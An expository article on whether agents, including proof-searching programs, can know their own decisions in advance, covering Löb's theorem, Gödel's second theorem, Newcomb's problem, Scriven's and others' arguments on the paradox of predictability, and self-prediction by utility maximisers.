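# When an agent can know its own decision in advance, and what unprovability prevents

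## What it means for a decision to be settled before it is made

In decision theory and the philosophy of action, self-prediction is a belief, a probability or a proof that an agent has, before it acts, about which action it will take. A deterministic agent's program and situation fix what it does, so it seems that an agent that knew both should be able to work out its choice in advance, as an astronomer works out an eclipse. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether a person could do this and still have a decision left to make. Since about 2009, a largely separate group of writers has asked the same question about computer programs that search for proofs about their own source code. For these programs, the answer depends on mathematical logic, particularly a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

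*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a small example. A program has to take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and its only goal is money. It has its own source code and the code of its universe, which pays out whichever note the program takes. Here the program is the agent, and the two actions are its options, meaning the actions it treats as open while it decides.

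The agent should obviously take the $10. The survey explains why this is harder to arrange than it looks by comparing two characters. One plays a video game from outside it, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to scores and never has to think about himself. The other lives inside her environment, so her choice is a fact about that environment, and she takes only one of her possible actions. If she knew enough about herself, she could apparently rule out the others, and then it is unclear what she is comparing when she looks for the best action.

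A program can have its own source code without paradox. It stores a template of itself with a gap, and an instruction to fill the gap with a quotation of the template. Programmers call such a program a quine. The general result is Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938, which *Löb's Theorem in Coq* (Bailitis, 2024) states as follows: for every computable function f from programs to programs, there is a program g that behaves exactly as f(g) does. So for any computation on source code, some program performs that computation on its own source code.

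### Four senses of "settled"

Someone who remarks that the agent's choice is already settled could mean any of four things.

1. The agent's program and situation determine its action.
2. Someone with a full description of both could compute the action.
3. The agent can prove, before it acts, which action it will take.
4. The agent believes with certainty, before it acts, that it will take that action.

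It is tempting to slide down this list, and each step of the slide fails.

Suppose a lamp sits beside the two notes, and the agent takes the $10 if the lamp is green and the $5 if it is red. The lamp is green if computer program number n eventually halts, and red otherwise. For every n the lamp has one colour and the agent has one action, so the agent's program and situation determine what it does. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method correctly answers, for every n, whether program n halts, so no single method can predict the agent's action for every n. (For any one fixed n, the action is trivially computable, because either the program "print $5" or the program "print $10" gives the right answer, though nobody may know which.) Slowness can also prevent prediction in practice. If the agent runs for a thousand years on the fastest hardware in existence, nobody will reach the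 answer before it does.

Suppose an agent's whole program is the single line "take the $10". Anyone who reads the line can compute the action, but the agent can't prove what it will do because it has no routine for proving things. An agent with such a routine can also fail, because at some point it has to stop searching and act. If it searches for a minute but would need an hour to find the shortest proof of what it will do, an observer with a faster machine can predict its action even though the agent can't.

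An agent can prove what its program will return and still be uncertain about what it will do, because the proof is about the program, and a physical machine has to take the $10. *Embedded Agency* observes that an AI may know its source code perfectly without perfectly knowing the hardware it runs on. An agent with a proof that its program returns "$10" could therefore reasonably keep its act credence, the probability it assigns to taking that option, at 0.999. It could also doubt the axioms used in the proof.

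Certainty differs from the other three. It requires no proof, and it can be false. Suppose a programmer types in an act credence of 1 for the $5 but never connects that number to the part of the code that chooses. The agent is then certain of taking the $5 and takes the $10. A proof in advance is more demanding. If its premises correctly describe the program and the situation, an agent that finds the proof has computed its action, and the program and situation did determine that action.

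### Maximisers, ties and Newcomb's problem

Most of the arguments about self-prediction concern agents that choose well by some standard, and the usual standard is expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers it; in the example, utility is dollars. When the agent is unsure what an option will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability given the option, and adds up the results:

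EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), where the sum runs over the outcomes o.

Suppose the $10 note has a 20% chance of being a worthless forgery. Its expected utility is then 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is still more than 5. If the chance is 60%, the expected utility is 4, so the agent should take the $5.

A maximiser is a program that calculates the expected utility of each option and returns the option with the highest. When one option is best, the preferences and probabilities already determine what a maximiser does, and an agent that knows it is one may be able to infer its choice from them. When two or more options tie for the highest expected utility, as with two genuine $10 notes on a table, the programmer has to add a further rule, such as "take the one on the left", and the agent would also have to know that rule to infer its choice.

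The formula does not specify how to interpret "the outcome's probability given the option". Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case where different interpretations recommend different choices. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already studied the agent and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Evidential decision theory compares the options by what the agent should expect to receive on learning that it has taken each one. Causal decision theory compares them by what each would cause, holding fixed whatever the agent's action cannot influence.

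If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential expected value of taking only the opaque box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and that of taking both boxes is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The causal calculation treats the million as already in place or absent. Whatever probability p the agent assigns to the million being there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so an agent who reasons causally takes both.

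The predictor is fanciful when the agent is human, but when the agent is a program, the predictor could be anyone with a copy of the source code and time to run it. The contents of the opaque box then depend directly on someone having computed the program's action in advance. *Embedded Agency* traces problems of this type to the agent being smaller than its environment, which leaves room there for copies of the agent or things very like it.

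Certainty about one's own action causes a problem for the evidential sum in particular. The probability of an outcome given an option is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the option. An agent that is certain it will take the $10 assigns probability 0 to taking the $5, so to work out what the $5 would be worth, it has to divide 0 by 0. It then has no value for the $5 to compare with the value of the $10. An agent that works with proofs avoids this division but has other difficulties, which take some logic to explain.

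### Formal systems and the sentence □P

A formal system S is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules for which a mechanical procedure can check whether a given text is a proof. The usual choice for S is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In *Incompleteness and Computability* (Zach, 2019), PA starts from eight simple axioms, for example that 0 is not the successor of any number, that different numbers have different successors, and that x + 0 = x. These eight alone form a much weaker system, Robinson's Q. PA adds induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

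S is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is consistent, since a contradiction is never true. But a consistent system can be unsound, which follows from Gödel's second theorem below.

PA is a theory of numbers, but the agent wants to reason about programs and proofs. Kurt Gödel made this possible by coding every string of symbols as a number. Schwarz's *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the symbol 0 the code 1 and the symbol = the code 5, so the string "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. A proof is a finite sequence of strings, so it has a number too. "The number n codes a proof of the sentence with number m" is then a relation between numbers, and since a machine can check it, a formula of arithmetic expresses it. For any sentence P, □P is the arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when some number codes a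 proof of P in S. Programs are also finite strings, so "the agent's program returns $10" is another sentence of arithmetic.

### The diagonal lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. Ordinary arithmetic has no word for "this sentence", so the proof constructs one with the diagonal lemma. For any property B that a formula can express, there is a sentence L such that S proves that L is equivalent to "L has property B".

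The construction is easier to see in English. The diagonalization of a predicate is the sentence formed by putting the predicate after its own quotation. For example, the diagonalization of "is short" is the sentence "'is short' is short". Diagonalizing the longer predicate "has a diagonalization with property B" gives a sentence that attributes property B to the diagonalization of the quoted predicate. That diagonalization is the sentence itself, so the sentence refers to itself without the words "this sentence", and it is true if and only if it has property B.

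Arithmetic uses code numbers to refer to formulas, much as English uses quotation marks. Let F(x) be the formula "the diagonalization of the formula with number x has property B", and let L be F applied to F's own number. The number of a diagonalization can be computed mechanically by substituting a numeral into a formula, and PA proves the values of all such mechanical functions. PA therefore proves that the diagonalization of F is L, and so that L is equivalent to the statement that L has property B. The construction is closely related to the quine, and Bailitis notes that the lemma and Kleene's recursion theorem have closely related proofs.

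### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent, in PA, to its own provability. Gödel's famous sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and a consistent system cannot prove it. About H it was hard to say anything: if provable it is true, if unprovable it is false, and both stories hang together. Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. Löb settled the matter two years later for formulas that meet certain natural conditions, and H turned out to be provable. His proof gave something much more general:

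If S proves "if P is provable, then P", then S proves P.

In symbols, if S proves □P → P, then S proves P. The proof uses three facts about □, which David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first set out in a 1939 textbook and Löb later simplified.

- (D1) If S proves A, then S proves □A. A proof of A is a finite object with a code number, and S can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of A.
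- (D2) S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "if A, then B" and a proof of A, join them and add B as a last line.
- (D3) S proves □A → □□A. This is D1 again, except that S now proves it as a general truth about itself. Schwarz puts the full argument for PA at about a dozen tedious pages.

Suppose that S proves □P → P. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence L is equivalent in S to "if L is provable, then P". S then proves each of the following lines.

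1. L ↔ (□L → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → P), which is one half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → P)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □L → □(□L → P), from line 3 by D2.
5. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 4 by D2.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □P, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □P → P, which is the supposition.
9. □L → P, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. □L, from line 10 by D1.
12. P, from lines 9 and 11.

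Lines 2 to 7 show, inside S, that if L is provable, then so is P. The proof uses the supposition only at line 8, to infer P from "P is provable". Line 9 is then the condition to which L is equivalent, so L follows. Since S has now proved L, the antecedent of line 9 holds, and P follows.

Schwarz introduces Löb's proof with Curry's paradox. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that C is true. Then the conditional it states holds, and since we have assumed that C is true, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if C is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what C states. So C is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof is the same argument with "provable" in place of "true". It avoids the paradox because the step from a sentence being provable to the sentence itself has to be added as a supposition, at line 8.

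The theorem rules out a certain kind of self-trust. Even a sound system proves "if P is provable, then P" only for those P that it proves anyway. Let A be the sentence "the agent takes the $10", and suppose a friend truthfully tells the agent that S contains a proof of A, but does not show it the proof. An agent that accepts only what S proves can infer A from "A is provable" only if it has a proof of □A → A. The twelve lines above convert any such proof into a proof of A, which is what the friend withheld.

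In a note for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of artificial agents, Patrick LaVictoire explains why the institute's papers cite the theorem so often. In the introduction, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) reprints, he says the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

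### Gödel's second theorem

Let P be a contradiction, written ⊥. The sentence "S is consistent" is ¬□⊥ ("no contradiction is provable"), which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If S proves this sentence, then by Löb's theorem S also proves ⊥, so S is inconsistent. Therefore no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he announced in 1931 with an outline of a different, longer proof.

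A consistent theory can still be unsound. If PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, so one can add "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom without producing a contradiction. The enlarged system is then consistent but proves a falsehood.

A consistent S also never proves ¬□A, the statement that A is unprovable in S, for any sentence A. A contradiction implies everything, so S proves that if ⊥ is provable, then A is provable. If S proved that even one sentence is unprovable, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which a consistent S cannot do. So an agent reasoning in a consistent S will never establish that S contains no proof that the agent takes the $5, even if S in fact contains none.

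### Tracing the run

Despite these limits, S can prove which action the agent takes if the agent is an ordinary program that halts.

At each moment of its run, a computer is in a definite state, which consists of the contents of its memory and the instruction it will execute next. Each state can be coded as a number, and a fixed arithmetical rule takes that number to the number of the next state. PA can prove the result of any single application of the rule, just as it can prove that 2 + 3 = 5. A proof of the agent's action can therefore be a transcript of the run, which begins with the starting state and derives each later state in turn until the program halts with "$10" as its output. Zach proves that even Robinson's Q is strong enough for this, since a program halts on a given input exactly when Q proves that it does. Both systems also prove that the program has no other output, so if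 the agent takes the $10, PA proves that it takes the $10 and that it does not take the $5.

When a program runs forever, a sound S may be unable to prove that it does. If S could prove this for every such program, we could find out whether any given program halts by searching for a proof that it halts and a proof that it doesn't, in parallel, until we found one. Turing showed that no method can decide this for every program. So there are agents that never choose, for which a sound S cannot prove that they never choose. The same limit applies to the lamp. When it is green, program n halts, and PA proves both that it halts and that the agent takes the $10. When it is red, there may be no proof of what the program or the agent does.

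An ordinary halting agent's action is thus always provable, but it remains open whether the agent can find a proof before it acts. It cannot find the transcript of its own run by searching, because the transcript is too long. Suppose that, before choosing, the agent checks every string of up to 100 binary digits to see whether it codes a proof about its action. There are more than 10³⁰ such strings, so the run has more than 10³⁰ steps, and the transcript needs at least one line for each. The transcript is therefore longer than any string the agent checks, and the same is true for any other limit on string length.

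But other proofs can be far shorter than a transcript. If the last line of the program is "whatever the search has found, take the $10", the agent can read that line and skip the 10³⁰ steps before it. If the program is a maximiser and one note is plainly worth more, comparing the two notes may also give a short proof. A short proof can cause problems, since a proof that the agent does not take the $10 also yields, by ordinary logic, a proof that taking it would pay nothing. And when the last line makes the action depend on what the search finds, a short proof has to establish what the search will find without running it.

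## Agents that act against predictions of their behaviour (from 1950)

A counterpredictive agent learns a prediction of its action and does something else. The simplest example is a box with a red light and a green light. An operator types in a prediction of which light will come on, and the box turns on the other. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that nothing in a deterministic world prevents anyone from building such a box. People can follow the same rule, and Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, imagines someone who makes it a policy to act against any prediction they hear. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature fix which light comes on, so an operator who knew both should be able to type in the right answer, yet whatever the operator types is wrong. Philosophers call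 this the paradox of predictability. It grew out of attempts, beginning in 1950, to show that full information about a deterministic system does not guarantee a correct prediction.

### Popper and MacKay

Karl Popper's 1950 article on indeterminism concerned a machine that predicts a world it belongs to, so it must also predict its own future states. Rummens and Cuypers, in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009), find three arguments in the article. In two of them, the machine cannot hold a complete and current description of itself, because the act of describing is another thing it would have to describe.

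Popper's other argument uses Gödel. Suppose someone will ask the machine tomorrow whether the information it then holds is consistent. If the information is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, the machine will never prove that it is. But to predict this failure from the same information, the machine would have to prove that a certain sentence is unprovable, and no consistent system of this kind can prove that about any sentence. Rummens and Cuypers answer that a programmer can make the machine respond to any question in pure mathematics with an error message, which is easy to predict. This reply is fair, because Popper needed a physical event that no machine could predict, and the machine's response to the question need not be one.

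Another of Popper's observations has held up better. Once a predictor interacts with the system it is predicting, the system's future depends partly on the predictor, so the predictor must also predict itself. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács treats this as the centre of the subject.

In 1960 Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on the brain, asked what a person whose action is being predicted would be right to believe. Suppose a scientist has a perfect record of Ann's brain as she considers the $5 note and the $10 note, and calculates that she will take the $10. Ann has not heard the forecast, and it is correct. If she believed it, her brain would no longer be in the recorded state, so the calculation would no longer apply. The scientist could instead look for a forecast that comes true if Ann believes it. But that forecast may be false if she doesn't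 believe it, so she makes no mistake by rejecting it.

MacKay's argument shows that there can be a true forecast of Ann's action which she would be wrong to accept. It does not support his stronger conclusion, that her choice is logically indeterminate until she makes it. Rummens and Cuypers observe that he counted a forecast as true only if it would stay true whether or not Ann heard it, and whether or not she believed it. Ordinarily a forecast is true if the predicted event happens. As long as the scientist keeps the forecast in a drawer, Ann takes the $10, so the forecast is true.

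### Scriven's proof

Ann has nothing against being predictable. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered an agent that does, and that works out the prediction for itself if nobody announces it. A predictor has to infer the agent's choice from some body of information I, under these conditions:

1. The agent chooses rationally between two or more options and is able to take any of them.
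2. Defying the prediction is worth more to the agent than the difference between its best and worst options.
3. The agent knows that the predictor is using I, and can calculate everything I implies about its choice before it has to choose.

Suppose a sponsor pays $6 for taking the note that the predictor did not name. Taking the $5 then yields $11 if the prediction is "$10", and taking the $10 yields $16 if the prediction is "$5". The second condition holds, since 6 is more than 10 − 5, so an ordinary agent that maximises money will defy either prediction.

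If I implies that the agent takes the $10, the predictor infers this and predicts "$10". The agent makes the same inference from the same information, so it knows the prediction and takes the $5. That conclusion is therefore false. The same argument applies if I implies that the agent takes the $5. Scriven concludes that I either contains something false or implies nothing about which note the agent takes, and that the predictor cannot rationally predict the choice from it.

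The predictor gains nothing by foreseeing the defiance and reversing its answer. Lewis and Richardson explain why in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, before attacking the proof. The agent copies the whole calculation, including any reversals, and defies the final answer. A third person who knows the prediction can easily predict the agent, unless the agent is set on defying that person too. Scriven notes that an agent with n options can defeat at most n − 1 predictors. For example, if the agent is choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note, and one forecaster predicts "$5" and another "$10", one of them will be right.

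The agent could also toss a coin, which would win the sponsor's $6 half the time. Copying the prediction wins it every time, which is worth $3 more on average than the coin. In general, the gain is the value of defiance divided by the number of options. The difference also matters for the argument, because an agent that tosses a coin is only as unpredictable as the coin.

Scriven expected the complaint that he had merely assumed an agent could do the opposite of what a perfectly informed predictor announced, so he proposed an experiment on himself. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an omniscient psychologist would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly defied at least one announcement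 the psychologist would have made. He admits that training a person to respond to "you will turn left" by turning right is fairly trivial.

### Whether both can finish calculating

Lewis and Richardson's 1966 objection concerns the third condition. Scriven assumed that the agent and the predictor could both have enough time at once. The agent needs enough time to copy the predictor's calculation, but the predictor also needs enough time, or its failure shows only that it was too slow.

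Suppose the predictor can only follow the agent's reasoning and write down the result, while the agent can only follow the predictor's reasoning and do the opposite. The predictor then needs at least one more step than the agent, and the agent needs at least one more than the predictor. No pair of step counts meets both requirements. Yet each side can beat any opponent with a fixed number of steps. A predictor with 1,001 steps can predict an agent that has 1,000, and an agent with 1,002 can defy that predictor.

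"Both can do enough calculation" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that for any agent there could be a predictor with enough time, and for any predictor there could be an agent with enough time, which Lewis and Richardson accept. Or it can mean that a predictor and an agent could each have enough time against the other. Scriven needs this second claim, but Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe it. He wanted to show that some agent defeats every predictor, but without the second claim he has shown only that every predictor fails against some agent.

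Scriven might give the agent unlimited time, so that it can always wait until the predictor has finished. But then the predictor could have unlimited time too. If either of them finished, the other could eventually finish, and the disputed premise would be true. So if the premise is false, both calculate for ever and the agent never chooses.

This defeats Scriven's proof as he stated it but does not help the operator of the box with two lights, because an agent that hears the prediction does not need to copy anything. Rummens and Cuypers require the predictor to print its answer at a fixed time before the action, say at 11:59 for an action at noon. However fast the predictor is, the agent still has a minute to read one word and do the opposite.

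### Announced predictions as fixed points

When someone announces a prediction x, the agent responds with an action f(x). The prediction is true exactly when f(x) = x, and mathematicians call such an x a fixed point of f. With two notes, the agent can follow any of four rules.

| Rule | Action after "$5" | Action after "$10" | True announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $5 | $5 | $5 | "$5" |
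| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | "$10" |
| Do as predicted | $5 | $10 | both |
| Do the other one | $10 | $5 | none |

Only the last rule makes a true announcement impossible, and even then the action can be known in advance. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that the predictor prints a default answer when it finds no fixed point. If the default is "$5", the predictor prints "$5" and the agent takes the $10. Everyone, including the predictor, can know this beforehand, but the predictor cannot announce it truthfully, because if it printed "$10" the agent would take the $5.

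Groups of people often respond to a prediction by degrees, so a public prediction of their behaviour can still come true. Suppose a pollster announces that a share x of voters will support a candidate, and the share who then do so is 0.8 − 0.5x, because some supporters stay at home when victory looks safe. Announcing 80% produces 40% support, and announcing 40% produces 60%. The announcement is true when x = 0.8 − 0.5x, which gives x = 0.8/1.5, or about 53.3%.

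In 1954, Herbert Simon in one paper and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in another showed that such an announcement exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. For a single percentage, the proof uses the difference f(x) − x, which cannot be negative at x = 0, since no share is below 0, or positive at x = 1, since no share is above 1. Because the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero somewhere from x = 0 to x = 1, and there f(x) = x.

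Scriven replied that an election result can jump as the published forecast changes, particularly at 50%, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose 55% of voters support a candidate, but a tenth of the electorate, all of them among her supporters, switch sides as soon as a poll shows her winning. Any forecast up to 50% gives her 55% of the vote, and any higher forecast gives her 45%, so no published forecast is true. If only 3% of the electorate would switch, a forecast of 52% comes true. Scriven added that the pollster relies on knowing how people would vote without the poll and how they respond to it, neither of which the voters know. A single rich voter who bought the same information could make the forecast false.

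An agent choosing one of two notes has no intermediate response to give, unless it randomises.

### Prediction, Rebellion and Co-implementation

Askell's (2019) *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that predicts people's next actions with 99% accuracy. It predicts Bob well when he hasn't seen its output, but researchers then ask it what he will do when he has. If the machine gives an action a probability of 50% or more, Bob doesn't do it, and if it gives a lower probability, he does. His response jumps at 50%, as in Scriven's election, so the machine fails even if it states a probability.

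Askell derives the conflict from three assumptions:

- **Prediction:** some process f always accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
- **Rebellion:** some process g, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something different.
- **Co-implementation:** someone successfully runs g with f supplying the prediction.

Suppose that f correctly predicts what g will do, and that g acts against any prediction it receives. If g receives f's output as input, either f's prediction is wrong or g does what f predicted, so at least one of these assumptions is false.

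Giving up Co-implementation would mean that the experiment never succeeds, perhaps because the machine breaks down or prints nonsense each time. Askell finds this unsatisfying, because the argument applies even if nobody ever tries the experiment, and a run of accidents would not explain why it could never work. Most people give up Rebellion in the case of the time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather, and conclude that he can't succeed. But it is hard to believe that Bob could not ignore a printed slip. Askell therefore gives up Prediction, much as Turing's proof rules out a program that correctly predicts whether any given program halts. This gives up little, because the predictions that fail are ones that affect the thing they are about, and f may still be right about every process that never receives its output.

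Askell is less sure that Rebellion should stay for self-prediction. Between forming an intention and acting on it, Bob may be unable to avoid an accurate belief about what he will do. If so, he can never rebel against that last belief.

### The cost of computing oneself

Bob could also try to predict himself by running his own decision procedure. Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program that runs its own source code to compute which note it takes, then takes the other one. This puts the same program on both sides of Lewis and Richardson's race. The program never takes either note, because it must first finish running a copy of itself, which must first finish running another copy, and so on. If the whole run took t steps, the simulation inside it would also take at least t steps, and the program would need at least one more to act on the result, so t would be at least t + 1, which is impossible.

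A program that has to simulate its whole run before acting never finishes, whether or not it is written to defy the prediction. For example, the program "run my own source code and take whichever note it takes" never finishes, although either "$5" or "$10" would be a true prediction of it.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that no quicker method lets a program predict itself in general. He considers "deciders", programs that answer yes or no to a numbered question. Each has a time limit that depends on the length of its program and of the question, and a decider that hasn't answered by then counts as answering no. Suppose a program F could predict every decider's answer to every question within the same limit. Then we could write a program G that receives a question number k, uses F to predict how decider k answers question k, and gives the opposite answer. G does little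 more than run F, so it also keeps within the limit, though a careful proof has to allow for the few extra steps. G is therefore a decider and has some number n. On question n, it gives the opposite of the answer F predicts for it, so F is wrong about G.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published this method of proof in 1965. A slower predictor can succeed by running each decider and stopping it when its time limit runs out. If the deciders have no time limits, no program can correctly predict, for every decider and question, whether the decider will answer yes, answer no or never answer.

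Lloyd infers that a decider cannot know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating the whole process of reaching it. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which is that any fast method is wrong about some decider. A particular decider may still be easy to predict. One example is a program whose last line is "whatever the search has found, take the $10". Lloyd gives another from his own life. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time but always order the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife knew all along that he would.

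Lloyd also offers his result as an explanation of why people feel free. Ismael replies that the length of the calculation doesn't matter, because someone who was simply given the result of the simulation could still act against it. An agent's ability to defy a prediction and the amount of computation the prediction requires are separate obstacles to predicting the agent. The box with two lights is easy to simulate, but nobody can correctly announce what it will do. Lloyd's theorem applies even to predictions that nobody announces.

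### What the paradox implies about determinism

Scriven thought he had shown that determinism does not imply predictability even in principle. He said that we can explain the agent's choice afterwards but cannot always infer it beforehand. Rummens and Cuypers trace this to an error in his proof. He moves from "I implies that the agent takes the $10" to "the predictor infers from I that the agent takes the $10". The implication is a relation between sentences, but the predictor's inference is an event in the world, with effects of its own. In a deterministic world, complete information does imply the action, but the predictor may be unable to derive and announce the prediction without making it false.

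They make the point by counting equations. The initial state of the universe, U, fixes both the prediction P and the action A, so P = g(U) and A = h(U) for some functions g and h. These two equations already determine P and A, but a correct prediction also requires P = A, which nothing guarantees. If an observer outside the universe makes the prediction, it is not an event in the universe. It is then a third unknown, P*, and the observer can always meet the requirement P* = A. Takács objects that they treat the predictor and the agent as separate systems and leave out the case where an agent predicts itself. The equations still apply to that case, since an agent's prediction of itself is also an event in the universe.

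Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that every example of the paradox depends on undecidability, the lack of any general method for solving a problem, as with Turing's halting problem. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, answers that some examples are decidable. He seems to be right, since anyone can work out what the box will do after each of the two possible inputs. Turing's proof and the box look alike because both use the rule "do the opposite".

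Ismael asks whether anyone inside a deterministic world could have the complete information. In relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so at 11:59 a predictor can have learned only of events from which light has had time to arrive. By noon, light from more distant events can reach the box and affect it. So nothing the predictor could have learned by 11:59 is enough, together with the laws, to determine what happens at noon.

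This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could predict everything, but it doesn't explain why the prediction about the box fails. Dorst makes a similar complaint in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* about explanations that appeal to imprecise measurement. A designer can build the box so that small errors in the predictor's data make no difference to which light comes on, and the announced prediction still fails. The predictor could also know enough about a well-shielded box to predict it whenever someone else chooses the input, but run into trouble when its own prediction is the input.

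Ismael's other explanation fits the box better. The predictor cannot work out what the light will do without using its own prediction, so it would have to know what it will predict before it has predicted it. The same dependence can be harmless. If you ask a computer "what answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays is true. Ismael thinks decisions are like this. When an agent asks itself what it will decide, any answer it settles on is correct, so it can choose the answer it prefers. In the table, this is the rule "do as predicted", which has two fixed points instead of none.

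### Predictions that the agent never receives

Suppose the predictor writes "$5" on a slip, seals it in an envelope and opens it after the agent has chosen. None of these arguments rules out the slip being right every time, even if the agent would have defied the prediction on seeing it. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, published in 2024, claims that the paradox has no implications for the predictability of deterministic systems. That is correct for sealed predictions. Defiance rules out only predictions that reach the agent, by announcement or by its own calculation, while it can still act otherwise and is disposed to do so.

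Sealing a prediction in an envelope may not keep it secret, because the predictor may give it away by acting on it. Scriven advised a predictor with secret data about an opponent to save the data until using it would bring a very large gain, because the opponent would be on guard afterwards.

An agent that predicts its own action cannot seal the prediction in an envelope, because it already knows whatever it has inferred. Whether the prediction can be correct then depends on how the agent responds to it. Programmers have deliberately designed some proof-searching agents to act against such predictions, but most agents have no reason to do so. If the sponsor withdraws the $6, for example, an agent that wants money can learn that it will take the $10 and still take it.

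## What a utility maximiser can deduce about its own choice (from the 1970s)

An agent that wants money and has no reason to defy predictions may be able to predict its own choice. It can reason that it always takes the option worth most, that the $10 note is worth most, and that it will therefore take the $10. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, makes the general claim that anyone who knows an agent's preferences and circumstances should be able to predict its decision, provided that the agent is rational and the preferences and circumstances don't change. We rely on such predictions about other people every day. Gilboa (2013), in *Free Will and Determinism*, thinks it safe to predict that if a $100 bill is lying on a sidewalk, someone will pick it up within five days, whether or not people have free will.

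Several philosophers, most of them writing since the 1970s, have argued that an agent cannot deduce its own choice while it is still deciding, or at least that doing so would leave it nothing to decide.

### The deduction and its premises

Let A be an option with an expected utility of 10, and B an option with an expected utility of 5. An agent can deduce that it will take A if all of the following hold:

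1. It knows that its options are A and B.
2. It knows the utilities and probabilities that give A the value 10 and B the value 5.
3. It knows that it is a maximiser.
4. It can do the calculation before it acts.
5. The values do not shift with the prediction.

Since 10 is more than 5, the agent will take A. It can prove this without a transcript of its run.

An agent that doesn't know all its options can be wrong about what it will choose. Suppose it predicts that it will take the $10, but just before acting it notices a $20 note under the table and takes that instead. If it had suspected there might be other notes, it could have concluded only that it would not take the $5, which remains true however many notes turn up.

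Suppose instead that the agent's utility for A is stored in a part of its memory that it hasn't read yet, and it knows only that this utility is either 10 or 4. It can then conclude that it will take A if the utility is 10 and B if it is 4. The agent doesn't need to know how its choice will turn out to predict what it will choose. For example, a gambler who always accepts the better of two bets can predict which bet she will accept without knowing whether it will win.

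An agent can also be a maximiser without knowing that it is one. Schick (2003), in *Surprise and Self-Knowledge*, finds a similar gap in the surprise exam puzzle. A teacher announces a surprise exam on Wednesday or Friday, and the students argue that it can't be on Friday, since by Thursday they would expect it. But even if the announcement is true and a student knows on Thursday that there was no exam on Wednesday, he may not believe the announcement, and so may not expect an exam on Friday. Similarly, an agent that knows A is best must also believe that it maximises to infer that it will take A. If it believes that it maximises 99 times in 100, it can be confident, but not certain, that it will take A.

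A utility maximiser may be unable to predict its choice because the calculation would take too long. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, argues that in rational choice theory no choice is difficult in principle, and that an agent maximising some value faces only the difficulty of calculating. A chess program that could follow every line of play to the end would know its best move, but no machine has time for that. A real program has to use a shortcut, and it can predict its move only if it knows which move the shortcut will recommend.

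The last premise excludes cases like Scriven's, where a sponsor pays the agent $6 to defy a prediction. But if the sponsor pays only $3, an agent that predicts "$10" would get $8 in total for taking the $5, so it takes the $10 and its prediction is true. The premise is therefore slightly stronger than necessary, because the values can shift with the prediction as long as the shift is smaller than the gap between the best option and the next best.

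### Picking between equal options

Now suppose A and B are each worth 10 and C is worth 5. The agent can deduce from the same premises that it will not take C, but not which of A and B it will take.

In a 1977 article, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sydney Morgenbesser called this kind of decision "picking" and reserved "choosing" for decisions in which the agent prefers one option to the others. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of being offered a bowl of candies that you take to be identical. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. If you could take the whole bowl, or would rather have none, you would have a best option and would choose it. Tied options do not have to look alike. Champagne points out that a shopper can be stuck between a can of soup and a banana if she wants them equally.

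Medieval philosophers discussed the same problem. Al-Ghazali imagined a man facing two equally tempting dates, and inferred that people must have some capacity for distinguishing between two similar things. In the better-known version, an ass named after Jean Buridan starves between two bales of hay. Leibniz denied that a person is ever in this position, arguing that perceptions too small to notice always supply a reason for one side.

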